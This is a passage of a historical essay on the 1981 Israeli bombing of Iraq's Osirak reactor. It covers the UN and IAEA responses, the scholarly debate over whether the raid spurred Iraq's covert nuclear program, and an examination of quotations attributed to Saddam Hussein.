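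Mallison argued that, by that standard, Israel had turned first to a military attack, which Kennedy had kept as a last resort. The comparison is fair with regard to evidence, since Britain could count the French warships and Kennedy could show the missiles, whereas Iraq had no bomb and Osirak was not yet running. Begin had also hurt his case by describing a secret chamber 40 meters below the reactor, a depth that Israel later corrected to four. Eklund told the Council that inspectors had known about this vault, which housed machinery for the control rods.

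Israel had been approaching France since 1975, so the charge that it bombed first and negotiated little is unfair. Mallison also thought it "decisive" that no other state had accepted Israel's claim of necessity. This is a legitimate legal argument, because customary international law develops partly from how governments react to one another's conduct. But governments also vote for political reasons, as the United States did.

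Blum's position is stronger than his use of Waldock suggests. In 1837 a commander could watch a steamer cross a river, but a nuclear missile may arrive within minutes, so a state's last chance to defend itself could come long before the attack. A rule that permits force only at the final moment could leave it no effective defense. But imminence is also evidence that an enemy has decided to attack, and a government that strikes years earlier has to predict a decision its enemy may never make. Osirak is also a poor example of a last chance, because Begin himself thought Iraq was one to three years from a weapon.

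A different defense avoids the question of imminence. In *War, Aggression and Self-Defence*, a textbook first published in 1988, the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein argued that the raid was justified because Israel and Iraq were still at war, so Israel was only resuming hostilities. He did not accept that it was anticipatory self-defense. Mallison had rejected the state-of-war argument in 1981, telling the senators that a merely technical state of war would equally excuse an Iraqi attack on Dimona.

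Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, avoided most of the dispute. After voting for the resolution, she explained that the United States judged the raid a violation of the Charter because Israel had "failed to exhaust peaceful means." On that view, a preventive strike might be lawful once diplomacy had failed, which Spain and Mexico would never have accepted. The Council condemned the raid unanimously without agreeing on which rule Israel had broken.

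### Condemnation without punishment

Uganda, Tunisia, East Germany and the Soviet Union wanted the Council to use Chapter VII against Israel. Syria asked for a ban on military, economic and technical aid. Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, told the Council after the vote that it had left out sanctions because of "the veto power of the United States."

American documents support him. On 12 June Reagan approved Haig's plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment," according to the archive's summary of Stoessel (1981), *U.S. Strategy for UN Security Council Meeting on the Israeli Raid*. Kirkpatrick told the Council that her government would approve nothing "unfairly punitive" toward Israel. Within that limit the Americans were willing to work with Iraq on the wording, as The Independent reports, and Kirkpatrick publicly praised Hammadi's good faith. Uganda's delegate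 said he would support the draft partly because Iraq could accept it.

The Defense Department had considered harsher measures, including cutting economic aid, halting arms sales, demanding inspections at Dimona and compensating Iraq. *Telegram from Washington Embassy to Foreign Office* (Ben-Zur, 1981), sent on 10 June, lists them. Ben-Zur, an Israeli diplomat, got the list secondhand from a contact who had learned what was in the Pentagon's paper, but it fits other reports that Weinberger, the defense secretary, wanted a tough response. Weinberger lost the argument and stayed angry with Begin's government. In August 1982 he told Reagan that he supported Peres's opposition, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid*.

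Officials softened further once they realized how much warning the Carter administration had received. A 15 June memo that Feith drafted for Allen, Reagan's national security adviser, was meant to make Reagan careful in public, so that Israel would not feel provoked into issuing "accurate contradictions." Two other papers from about the same day are both titled *Political Strategy for Responding to Israeli Attack*. In one, Stoessel (1981) proposed a more restrained approach. In the other, Allen (1981) told Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law and should treat the raid "as a political rather than a legal question."

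A 1952 agreement allowed Israel to use American weapons, including the aircraft in the strike, only for internal security, legitimate self-defense or the defense of its region. Haig had told Congress that a substantial violation "may have occurred," and the administration held up a delivery of F-16s. Time reported that week that four were waiting to leave Fort Worth. The Wilson Center gives six, but Time's figure is the better one for June. The administration resumed deliveries in August without ruling on whether Israel had acted in self-defense.

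The memo of 15 June is also in tension with Kirkpatrick's speech. Feith and Allen wrote that American pressure on France and Italy "was not effective." Four days later Kirkpatrick condemned the raid on the grounds that peaceful means remained. She could have defended both statements by pointing to Mitterrand's new government or to the fuel that France had not yet delivered, but she named no particular remedy in her speeches to the Council. Her reasoning let the United States condemn the raid without declaring every preventive strike illegal.

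### The quarrel at the IAEA

Iraq then sought from the IAEA the punishment it could not get from the Council. The agency's board had already condemned the raid on 12 June, with the United States voting against, and had asked the annual conference of all members to consider suspending Israel's rights. The U.S. Department of State's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a December intelligence report, describes what followed.

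Iraq came to the September conference in Vienna with a draft that would have expelled Israel. Many developing countries thought expulsion would defeat the aim of bringing Israel under safeguards, so Algeria proposed a version that only suspended it. American diplomats lobbied in Vienna, New York and several capitals to gather the one-third of votes needed to block suspension. They also warned that if suspension passed, the United States would leave the conference and reconsider its participation in the agency. Iraq then agreed to postpone the question of suspension for a year. The conference adopted the amended text by 51 votes to 8, with 27 abstentions. The text also ended technical assistance to Israel, which had been worth about $145,000 in 1980.

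The State Department's summary gives the impression that the conference had already decided to cut off Israel's rights in 1982 unless Israel accepted safeguards, but in the resolution, which the report reprints, the members agreed only to "consider" doing so.

In September 1982 the conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegates walked out, and the United States did not resume full participation until February 1983, after the agency had clarified Israel's status, according to the Wilson Center. In reports to Congress, the Reagan administration had meanwhile questioned the reliability of safeguards, but it returned because it saw no alternative to them. Many of Israel's critics had set out to defend the inspection system, but they deprived it of its most powerful member's support for some months.

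### What became of redress

Israel never compensated Iraq. Blum had ruled it out three days before the vote. He asked whether the Allies had paid for the Nazi atomic plants they bombed, and promised that Israel would pay what they had, "not one brass farthing more." Kirkpatrick weakened Iraq's claim to redress as soon as the Council had recognized it, by adding that redress must be understood "in the full legal context" of relations in the region. On that reading, Israel could have answered any demand for payment by citing Iraq's part in three wars against Israel.

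Iraq tried again in the General Assembly. On 13 November 1981 the Assembly demanded, by 109 votes to 2 with 34 abstentions, that Israel pay for the damage and the deaths. Only Israel and the United States voted against, and most Western and Latin American countries abstained. The Security Council can make a state pay, but the Assembly cannot. The Council set up no compensation commission for Osirak, though it set one up under Chapter VII ten years later, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and that commission compensated victims out of Iraq's oil revenue.

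### The resolution as a precedent

At the Council's meeting on 16 June 1981, Yemen's delegate already used the phrase "Begin doctrine" and warned that if the world accepted it, any country could attack any other and call it self-defense. The resolution has not restrained Israel, which bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, has struck Iranian nuclear sites since 2025, and still keeps inspectors out of Dimona.

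Farley's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* concludes that international condemnation has little long-term effect. Farley argues that the raid became "respectable" with time, which probably made it easier for the United States and others to consider preventive attacks. This fairly describes how opinion changed, especially in Washington, but it does not show that the law changed too. A government can welcome the result of a strike without accepting a general right to use force to achieve it.

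The Council's later conduct is hard to interpret. It did not condemn the American bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991, but it had already authorized force to free Kuwait, so the United States did not have to claim that a nuclear site justified an attack. The Council also passed no resolution against Israel over its strikes on the Syrian reactor in 2007 or the Iranian sites in June 2025, but this does not show that its members had come to think such strikes lawful. In 2007 Syria was hiding what had been destroyed, and in 2025 any condemnation would have needed the consent of the United States, which had joined the bombing.

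The IAEA has kept closer to the 1981 position. In the years after Osirak, its members resolved that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. Director General Rafael Grossi reminded its board of those resolutions on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran.

Lawyers writing about Iran have returned to the arguments that Blum and Otunnu made. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, published *Is Israel's Use of Force Against Iran Justified by Self-Defence?* in June 2025 and concluded that, on the public evidence, it was not. He argued that even under a generous view of imminence, which lets a state use its last opportunity to prevent an attack, the state would need evidence that its enemy had committed itself to attacking. He found little sign that Iran had resolved to use a bomb against Israel once it had one. Under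 a test like his, a leader's authentic statement that he would use such a weapon could be evidence of a firm decision, but would not prove it. In 1981 the Council did not have to decide how much weight to give such a statement, because Israel could not produce one that named the reactor.

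## The case that the strike started a covert weapons program

On 17 August 1981, two months after the Security Council's vote, the State Department's intelligence bureau assessed what Iraq would do next. Its analysts thought the bombing had set Iraq's nuclear research back for a time by limiting its access to materials and foreign help. But in a passage The Independent quotes, they added that the bombing might "have heightened Iraq's interest in eventually acquiring a nuclear weapons capability."

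Thirty years later, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer made the fullest case that their worry was justified, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that the raid strengthened Saddam's resolve and "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist," but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapons capability.

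Before her article, two British journalists, Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory, had argued in a book reviewed by The Washington Times (2000) that the raid hardened Saddam's resolve and taught him to hide the work and spread it over hundreds of research units. Two American political scientists took up the argument while Washington was debating an attack on Iran, Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) and Richard Betts in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006).

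Betts and Reiter agree with Braut-Hegghammer only in part. Betts sees no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's program and thinks it may have accelerated it, whereas Braut-Hegghammer accepts that Iraq had to take a slower route. Reiter thinks Iraq was already seeking a bomb before 1981. He called the Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri's claim that the weapons program began in the aftermath of the raid "probably an overstatement." Braut-Hegghammer's finding is close to Khadduri's claim, so Reiter disagrees with the most distinctive part of her argument.

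### Iraq's effort before June 1981

Unlike earlier writers, Braut-Hegghammer had access to the people who had worked on the program. After the 2003 invasion, she interviewed several of its scientists, including its leader, the British-trained physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, according to Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* (Arms Control Association, 2012). For her book *Unclear Physics* (2016), which compares Iraq's failure with Libya's, she spent years in archives and interviewed decision-makers from both countries, according to the Wilson Center's seminar notice, also titled *Unclear Physics*.

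From these sources she concluded that Iraq's nuclear effort was in a state of "drift" just before the raid. In a passage that Ramberg quotes, she calls the pursuit of a weapons capability "both directionless and disorganized." Iraq lacked steady political direction, basic organization and large facilities outside foreign oversight. In her 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she added that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later obtained a more suitable, uninspected reactor, not to make bomb plutonium there.

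She therefore denies that Iraq had a weapons program before the raid, but not that it had weapons ambitions. Saddam's private remarks leave little doubt that it did. On her reading of Osirak's purpose, Iraq might eventually have begun covert work even without the attack, in which case the raid made that work start sooner and changed its form. Reiter similarly writes that Iraq probably turned to secret work sooner than it otherwise would have.

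The evidence against her concerns the two years before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to defy the NPT and build a weapon, and that in late 1979 the Iraqis estimated how much plutonium Osirak could make. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, wrote the official American history, *Nuclear* (2004). It records that between 1979 and 1982 Iraq bought large quantities of uranium from several countries and reported only some of the purchases to the IAEA.

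Her witnesses also had reasons to deny an earlier weapons aim. If Jafar and his colleagues had worked on a bomb before 1981, they had helped Iraq break the NPT while assuring inspectors that their work was peaceful, and Begin had been right about them. They could defend a program begun after the strike as a response to an attack on their country. Khadduri wrote a second book with two fellow scientists, Dhafir Selbi and Zuhair Al-Chalabi, partly to answer two other Iraqi scientists whose books they considered full of misinformation in support of American claims about Iraq's weapons. *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (Musings on Iraq, 2024) describes the three as patriots proud of their work.

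The witnesses on the other side are no more reliable. Reiter's source for the order of December 1979 is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who defected to the United States. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and later head of the nuclear program, called Hamza a "professional liar." David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, came to think that Hamza had begun exaggerating his experiences in Iraq.

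Part of Braut-Hegghammer's case rests on Saddam's actions rather than on testimony. In 1979 Saddam arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior nuclear scientist, over an alleged link to the outlawed Dawa party, and then jailed Jafar, who had complained about the arrest. A ruler running an urgent bomb project would have had strong reasons to keep both men at work. Reiter dates Jafar's arrest to 1979 and Ramberg to 1980. Jafar's résumé lists 20 months in jail, and he was released in September 1981, which puts the arrest around January 1980 and supports Ramberg's date. His imprisonment also limits his value as a witness, because he was in jail for the last year and a half before the raid.

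The Iraq Survey Group's chronology also supports her claim. Its investigators had no motive to protect Iraqi scientists, and the first office they list for secret enrichment work dates from January 1982. The claim therefore holds if "program" means an organized effort with a staff and a mandate to produce weapons material outside inspection. But it does not mean that Iraq had made no preparations, since the unreported uranium purchases are hard to explain as ordinary research.

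### The decision to go on in secret

Saddam released Jafar in September 1981 and brought him back to the nuclear program, which Jafar eventually ran. According to Jafar's memoir, which Reiter cites, Saddam asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons and Iraq could not, said Iraq would need "something to deter them with," and told Jafar to recover from the bombing and build a weapon secretly. Jafar published this account 24 years later, but a captured Iraqi record, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981), supports the gist of it. According to its summary, Saddam discussed the raid in October 1981 and gave his reasons for pursuing nuclear weapons.

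Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the NPT rather than leave in protest, because leaving would look like proof of Iraq's real intentions, and staying would let the Iraqis learn to deceive the inspectors. He described the plan to UN inspectors after the Gulf War. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes him: "Let Israel believe it destroyed our nuclear capacity." Iraq would accept the world's sympathy and carry on in secret.

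In January 1982 the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission set up an Office of Studies and Development to work on uranium enrichment. Its scientists looked at several methods, including gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Gaseous diffusion forces uranium gas through fine barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation uses magnets to bend the paths of lighter and heavier atoms by different amounts. The United States had used this method for its wartime bomb and then given it up as wasteful. Its details had been public for years, so Iraq could build much of the equipment itself.

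Iraq continued to pursue the plutonium route after the strike. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new Osirak, and Iraq negotiated with France until the talks broke down in 1984 or 1985. Jafar's organization then began to design its own reactor, known as Project 182. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), the organization let the project lapse in mid-1988, while it was still a design, because electromagnetic separation had a higher priority. This history supports the less quoted half of Braut-Hegghammer's finding. Iraq tried for years to replace the reactor, and put most of its effort into enrichment when it could not.

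### Six slow years

Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins of Osirak, believed that the raid started Iraq's weapons program. An article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that draws on his view describes a well-funded and "fast-paced" program that Saddam established in September 1981. The date is about right, but the program moved more slowly than the article suggests. Iraq spent most of its war with Iran studying enrichment methods, and the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq took serious steps only near the war's end, in 1987 and 1988.

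In the meantime, scientists had made Saddam a rash promise. Selbi, Al-Chalabi and Khadduri write that at a meeting in 1985 one of the Commission's directors pledged a nuclear bomb by 1990. They say his colleagues were shocked, because he had not consulted them and their work was still theoretical. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer describes a vaguer promise of a major breakthrough by 1990 and attributes it to the leading scientists together. Selbi, Al-Chalabi and Khadduri put the blame on the unnamed director alone, which is a reason to treat their account with some caution.

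By 1987 the scientists could see that they would miss the deadline. They quarreled and reorganized, but nobody told Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they made the serious mistake of blaming another state agency, run by Hussein Kamil. Saddam gave Kamil control of the weapons program. Kamil, who was notoriously brutal to his staff, threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, but never imprisoned anyone for it.

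Braut-Hegghammer traces these failures to the way Saddam ruled. He had built a bloated state of competing agencies that blamed one another. He knew nothing about nuclear science and heard only what his scientists chose to tell him. They spent whole days in meetings arguing over who was at fault. If this explanation is right, Iraq's slowness was partly Saddam's doing, and the raid cannot be credited with all of it.

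In April 1987 Kamil formed a team to study what Iraq would need to start a nuclear weapons program. Its report became the basis of what the Iraq Survey Group calls a "formally constituted" program. The late date complicates Braut-Hegghammer's argument, because if Iraq's loose activities before 1981 do not count as a weapons program, a critic can reasonably ask whether the enrichment research of 1982 to 1986 does. The best answer is that Saddam had by then ordered a secret effort and Jafar's office was carrying it out, however slowly. But the six-year gap still weakens the claim that the strike "triggered" the program, since much else happened in that time, including most of the Iran-Iraq War.

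The work moved quickly after 1987, when Iraq began building a large electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya. In August 1988 it started on a complex at Al Athir for designing and making weapons. The same month, German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad. Braut-Hegghammer notes that Kamil was ignoring Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. In January 1989 the electromagnetic and weapons work received the cover name Petrochemical Project 3, with Jafar in charge under Kamil. As of 1988, Iraq planned to have its first weapon in 1991.

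### The rush of 1990 and the inspectors' discoveries

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and then began a crash program to make a single bomb from uranium it already had. Kamil's scientists planned to take the highly enriched reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, which was under IAEA safeguards, and enrich part of it further in 50 centrifuges. The stock included about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which France had delivered in 1980 and which remained after Israel destroyed the reactor.

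Under its crash program, Iraq intended to divert safeguarded reactor fuel after a routine inspection in November 1990 and have the uranium metal ready by April 1991. Kamil told Saddam that autumn that they were on the verge of having nuclear weapons, but Iraq had still not built the 50 centrifuges it planned or finished designing the bomb. The IAEA later judged that Iraq's separate, longer effort to enrich its own uranium would not have produced a first device before late 1992.

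American and allied bombing ended Iraq's centrifuge and electromagnetic enrichment programs in January 1991. By then Iraq had one centrifuge running on a test stand, and its electromagnetic machines had produced micrograms of enriched uranium. Braut-Hegghammer's word "threshold" therefore overstates Iraq's progress if it is taken to mean that a bomb was weeks away. She estimates that Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

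The UN's cease-fire terms required Iraq to declare everything. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* (1998), a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists, describes Iraq's response. In April 1991 Iraq listed only material the IAEA already knew about. Its soldiers buried the electromagnetic equipment, dug it up and moved it from site to site by truck. Inspectors waiting at the front gate of one military camp photographed a convoy leaving by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment program.

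Iraq still denied working on a weapon. That September, inspectors found a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back for about six hours and removed the papers on weapons design, but the inspectors had kept enough to prove what Al Athir was for. Iraq admitted the site's purpose on 21 October. More records came in 1995, when Kamil fled to Jordan and Iraq handed over papers that it said he had hidden on a farm. The IAEA eventually held nearly all of the 1,572 technical reports that Petrochemical Project 3 had issued.

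Inspectors demolished more than 50,000 square meters of buildings. They found no sign that Iraq had made a weapon or more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. The documents support Braut-Hegghammer's argument by establishing the size and purpose of the later program without relying on the scientists' memories, but they are less useful for her claim about the period before the raid.

### Where the figures come from

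Writers who argue that the raid backfired often use a comparison that appears in Reiter's article. He writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after the attack. He cites Jafar's memoir and an interview Hamza gave to CNN in February 2003 for these numbers, but does not indicate which figure came from which man.

The larger numbers were circulating long before that. David Kay, who led early UN nuclear inspections in Iraq, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in October 1991 that the program had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The following July, *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay 1992) repeated the estimate and valued the program's equipment and personnel at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Hamza may have been repeating what he had read, so his figures should not count as independent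 confirmation.

The $10 billion is thus the top of a rough range and covers 1981 to 1991. Reiter does not explain what period or activities the $400 million covers. The $400 million is also hard to reconcile with another of Jafar's statements, his estimate to inspectors that the raid alone had cost Iraq almost a billion dollars. Iraq could hardly have lost more than twice what it had spent, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

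The staff figures are more reliable than the budget figures, which are too uncertain to compare. The Iraq Survey Group gives only rough figures, "several hundred" people in the enrichment office in 1982 and "several thousand" in the whole program in early 1991, but these are compatible with growth from 400 to 7,000. The new office was still small in 1982, more than six months after the raid. The program grew roughly tenfold or more, but most of that growth probably came after 1987, when Iraq started building plants.

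### How an attack could have this effect

Braut-Hegghammer and her allies describe several ways the raid could have led to the covert program, though the evidence for them is uneven. The most obvious is that it gave Saddam a stronger motive. His remarks to Jafar fit this, and Jafar also told inspectors that the world's failure to punish Israel had helped push Iraq toward deception. CIA analysts, however, judged in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the strike had been a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range nuclear ambitions. Both views can be right, since the raid could have made Saddam want to reach the same goal sooner.

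Increased funding is a weaker explanation, at least for the early years. Khadduri recalled that the scientists went "full speed ahead" with unlimited resources. But the National Security Archive's researchers write in the briefing reprinted by Shafaq News that the war with Iran left Iraq with limited funds for nuclear research, and Project 182 later ended for lack of resources. Iraq's heaviest investment began in the late 1980s. By then Saddam had other reasons to spend, including the promise he had been given for 1990.

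The evidence that the raid taught Iraq to hide its work is much better. Reiter reports that Iraqi officials learned from the Soviet KGB how to disperse factories, mask their heat and build walls that would blow out and leave the frame standing. Kay found buildings inside buildings, and two plants with the same design and purpose that the Iraqis had made to look different. At Tarmiya, the Iraqis hid the power and water lines and used light security so that the site would seem unimportant.

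Writers often say, mostly figuratively, that the raid drove the program underground. Iraqi engineers studied putting reactors underground but gave up the idea because of the cost. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the site Israel had bombed, and this worried the staff. Escorts led IAEA inspectors along fixed paths there, and the agency learned only after the Gulf War, from aerial photographs, how many buildings its inspectors had never entered.

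Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid in a 2004 article, argued that secrecy also hurt Iraq's program, because scattering the work strained coordination and slowed progress. Reiter objects that Tamsett gives no examples and that Saddam's state was already heavily compartmentalized before 1981. Tamsett's suggestion is still plausible, since the program's scientists complained that their work was uncoordinated.

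The raid also removed foreign supervision. Under the contract, French personnel would have stayed at Osirak through 1989, and France could have cut off the fuel if it found misuse. Ramberg calls the loss of the reactor "a liberation of sorts" for Saddam, because it rid him of French managers and monitors while he still professed loyalty to the NPT. This is convincing for the reactor itself, but it is less clear that a French team there would have noticed enrichment research in another building, when visiting inspectors did not. The war with Iran had also driven many of the French away before Israel struck.

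Finally, Braut-Hegghammer argues in her Belfer Center brief that an attack can give outsiders a false sense of security. Foreign governments missed the program. According to a 1992 article in the IAEA's bulletin, there had been press speculation about clandestine work in Iraq but, as far as the agency knew, no hard information. During the 1991 air campaign, allied forces bombed most of the important sites but did not find the centrifuge laboratory at Rashidiya or the centrifuge factory under construction at Al Furat.

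It is harder to show that the raid caused this ignorance. Western intelligence agencies had assumed that no country would revive electromagnetic separation, and that they would easily detect such a large, energy-intensive process if one did. The State Department's analysts in 1981 and the CIA's in 1983 had both warned that Iraq's nuclear ambitions survived. Governments had therefore been warned, but they ignored the threat for reasons other than the raid or looked in the wrong places.

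Braut-Hegghammer proposes that the effect of attacking a nuclear program depends on how advanced the program is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, while one that can already produce its own weapons material may speed up, and those in between could go either way. Iraq in 1981 is hard to place. It still depended on France and Italy for its main facilities, which would put it near the less advanced states, the ones an attack should discourage most. But it also had trained physicists, oil revenue and a ruler who had wanted a bomb for years.

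## What Saddam Hussein had said, in public and in private

At his press conference on 9 June 1981, Begin acknowledged that people were asking for proof that Iraq meant to make bombs. He offered "only one short quotation out of many," which he said came from the Baghdad newspaper al-Thawra of 4 October 1980, four days after Iran's air attack on the reactor. According to the version he read, the Iranian people need not fear the reactor because it was "not intended to be used against Iran, but against the Zionist enemy."

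Begin based his conclusion on the verb in the quotation. He argued that nobody can use electricity against Iranians or Israelis, so a reactor that Iraq would use against Israel had to produce something else, "in other words, an atomic bomb." The inference is sensible if the wording is accurate. Time repeated the quotation without questioning it and wrote that Begin had built his rationale "on Iraqi documents."

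Defenders of the raid were reportedly circulating a list of eight Iraqi quotations in Washington, with this one at the top, and a congressional office asked the Congressional Research Service to verify it. Patricia Schwarzwalder and Clyde Mark did the work, consulting the CIA, the State Department, the Israeli embassy and lobbying groups on both sides, and reported on 15 June.

### How an editorial became a threat

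The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American agency that translated foreign news media, searched that day's issue of al-Thawra and its supplement and did not find the sentence. The issue contained an article about the reactor, but its author accused Iran's rulers of conspiring with Israel to destroy a plant that Iraq had built "for peaceful purposes."

The nearest match was a front-page editorial of the same date in al-Jumhuriyah, a newspaper that Iraq's Information Ministry published. The editorial asked whether Iran or Israel would gain from an attack on the reactor. It argued that the reactor could not threaten Iran, because Iraq regarded the Iranian people as brothers. It said that Israel, however, feared the reactor and had warned that it would try to destroy it by any available means, "especially since the reactor constitutes a grave danger for 'Israel.'" The next sentence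 reads, "That is what Begin and Zionist enemy circles have said."

The line Begin read out differs from the editorial in three ways. It joins the reassurance to Iran to the clause about Israel, omits the attribution to Begin, and replaces "constitutes a grave danger" with "intended to be used against." The last change mattered most, because it turned a fear that the writer ascribed to Israel into an Iraqi purpose, and Begin's inference depended on that purpose. Begin was presenting as an Iraqi admission something that an Iraqi writer had reported as Begin's own opinion. A suspicious reader could still take "grave danger" as a boast, and the ministry may not have minded, but the editorial does not state what Iraq intended to do.

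Begin probably did not invent the line. Daniel Bloch, political correspondent of the Israeli newspaper Davar, reported on 14 June that the only source anyone had found was an article by another Israeli paper's Arab affairs correspondent, and that the article had no basis either. Davar was close to the Labor movement and had a motive to embarrass Begin two weeks before the election, but the American researchers reached the same result about al-Thawra. Bloch also reported that the Foreign Ministry had ordered its envoys to stop using the quotation, and that Blum had based part of his planned speech to the Security Council on it. This was the story that Iraq's delegate read to the Council two days later.

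Israel also changed its account of who had made the remark. In its statement of 8 June it named the ruler of Iraq, but the next day Begin attributed the remark to a newspaper. Bloch pointed out that al-Jumhuriyah's editorial did not quote Saddam.

### The other seven quotations

Schwarzwalder and Mark could not find a second quotation on the list in its stated source, a Lebanese magazine of September 1975. Saddam had supposedly called the acquisition of nuclear technology "the first Arab attempt towards nuclear arming," but the magazine's article dealt mainly with Iraq's relations with France. They could not check two others, a speech by Iraq's ambassador to Brazil and a Kuwaiti newspaper's report about the oil minister. Three more were in the sources cited, but they thought the list's compilers had taken them out of context in ways that might distort their meaning. Only one of the remaining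 quotations was fully correct, and it did not mention nuclear weapons.

The researchers were too lenient toward Iraq on one of the three statements. Naim Haddad, a senior member of the Revolutionary Command Council, the body that formally ruled Iraq, told an Arab League meeting in 1977 that "the Arabs must get an atom bomb." The list omitted that he was responding to reports that Israel might already have one. That explains why he wanted a bomb, but it does not change what he said. His remark was the best evidence of declared intent on the list, and Begin would have done better to cite it. But Haddad was speaking of the Arabs in general, four years before the raid, and did not mention the reactor.

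The ambassador made a similar argument in his unverified remark, supposedly asking what prevented Iraq from developing the same capacity if Israel had a bomb or was close to one. Saddam later said much the same. *Saddam Hussein's Nuclear Vision* (Cigar, 2011), a study published by the US Marine Corps University, quotes him as believing that Arabs had the right "to possess any weapon which their enemy has." Claiming this right gave his rivals grounds for suspicion, but it was not an announcement that he was acquiring such weapons.

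### Saddam's public position before the raid

In public, Saddam denied wanting a bomb. An interviewer for al-Watan al-Arabi, an Arabic magazine in Paris, asked him whether Iraq was trying to make one. According to a summary that Iraq's news agency released on 31 January 1980, he answered that the theory was known all over the world, but that a state needed a high scientific level in every field before it could use the atom for military purposes, and that Iraq still had "a great gap" to bridge. He said Iraq's plans were peaceful, called bringing atomic weapons into the region "extremely harmful and dangerous", and said the Middle East, including Israel, should be free of them.

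The list of quotations included only Saddam's sentence about scientific levels, which sounds ominous on its own. His full answer is mostly a denial, but part of it is about ability. That part did little to reassure Israel, because Iraq was buying foreign reactors and training partly to close the scientific gap.

Saddam was blunter with foreign journalists in Baghdad on 21 July 1980. According to Robert Fisk of The Times of London, he told them, "We have no programme concerning the manufacture of the atomic bomb." He mocked Israel for portraying Arabs as backward people who rode camels and then accusing them of building a bomb. But Fisk also wrote that Saddam had implied several times that Arab nations would be able to use atomic weapons. Saddam warned that anyone who wanted to be Iraq's enemy could expect Iraq to be "totally different in the very near future."

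An editorial in the same issue of The Times predicted that most readers would respond to the denial with "He would, wouldn't he?" Its writer thought Saddam might be telling the truth, but worried more that Iraq would be able to make nuclear weapons by about 1985. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no organized weapons program before the raid, the denial may have been accurate in a narrow sense, though it hid Saddam's ambition to acquire such weapons.

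His most threatening authentic statement came a month later, on 19 August 1980, when he spoke at a Baghdad housing project about how Arab states should respond to countries that moved their embassies to Jerusalem. According to the Iraqi news agency's summary, he thought it would be better "to destroy Tel Aviv with bombs" than to boycott those countries, and that until the Arabs could do that, they should use whatever weapons they had. This is the quotation that the congressional researchers found to be correct.

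Iraq already had ordinary bombs and aircraft, so a listener could reasonably wonder what kind of bomb it still lacked. Saddam may also have meant that Iraq could not reach Tel Aviv or could not act without other Arab governments, whose cooperation he discussed in the same speech. Later in the speech he complained that Israel was making a fuss about "an alleged atomic bomb in Iraq" and said Iraq's nuclear work was peaceful. His wish to bomb an Israeli city was strong evidence of hostility, but the speech was only weak evidence about the reactor.

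Saddam dropped some of this caution after the raid on Osirak. Later in June 1981 he publicly urged other countries to help the Arabs obtain nuclear weapons to balance Israel's. That was much closer to the declaration Begin had needed, but Saddam made it partly in response to the raid.

### What American forces found after 2003

The American-led invasion of 2003 gave outsiders access to what Saddam had told his officials, because American forces captured millions of state records, including tapes of his meetings. Woods, Palkki and colleagues (2010) published translated excerpts in *A Survey of Saddam’s Audio Files 1978–2001* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, but often had to estimate the excerpts' dates. Chardell (2023), a historian who has used the records, warns that the English translations are poor and that most of the Arabic originals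 are unavailable. The collection also has large gaps on this subject, because Iraq spent years hiding and destroying records about its weapons.

The earliest relevant record is a lecture that Saddam gave on 3 June 1978 at al-Bakr University, a military college. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Speech Given by Saddam Hussein* (2013) gives its subject as the role of Iraq's armed forces in the Arab-Zionist conflict. Hal Brands and David Palkki quote the passage on nuclear weapons in *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, August 2011). Saddam told the officers that when Arab armies began to deploy, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb. "If they do not have the atom, they will stop," he said of the Arabs. "For that reason they should have the atom." He argued that if Iraq had it too, the conventional armies could fight without either side using nuclear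 weapons. He added that an Arab bomb would finish Israel, while an Israeli bomb "will not end the Arabs."

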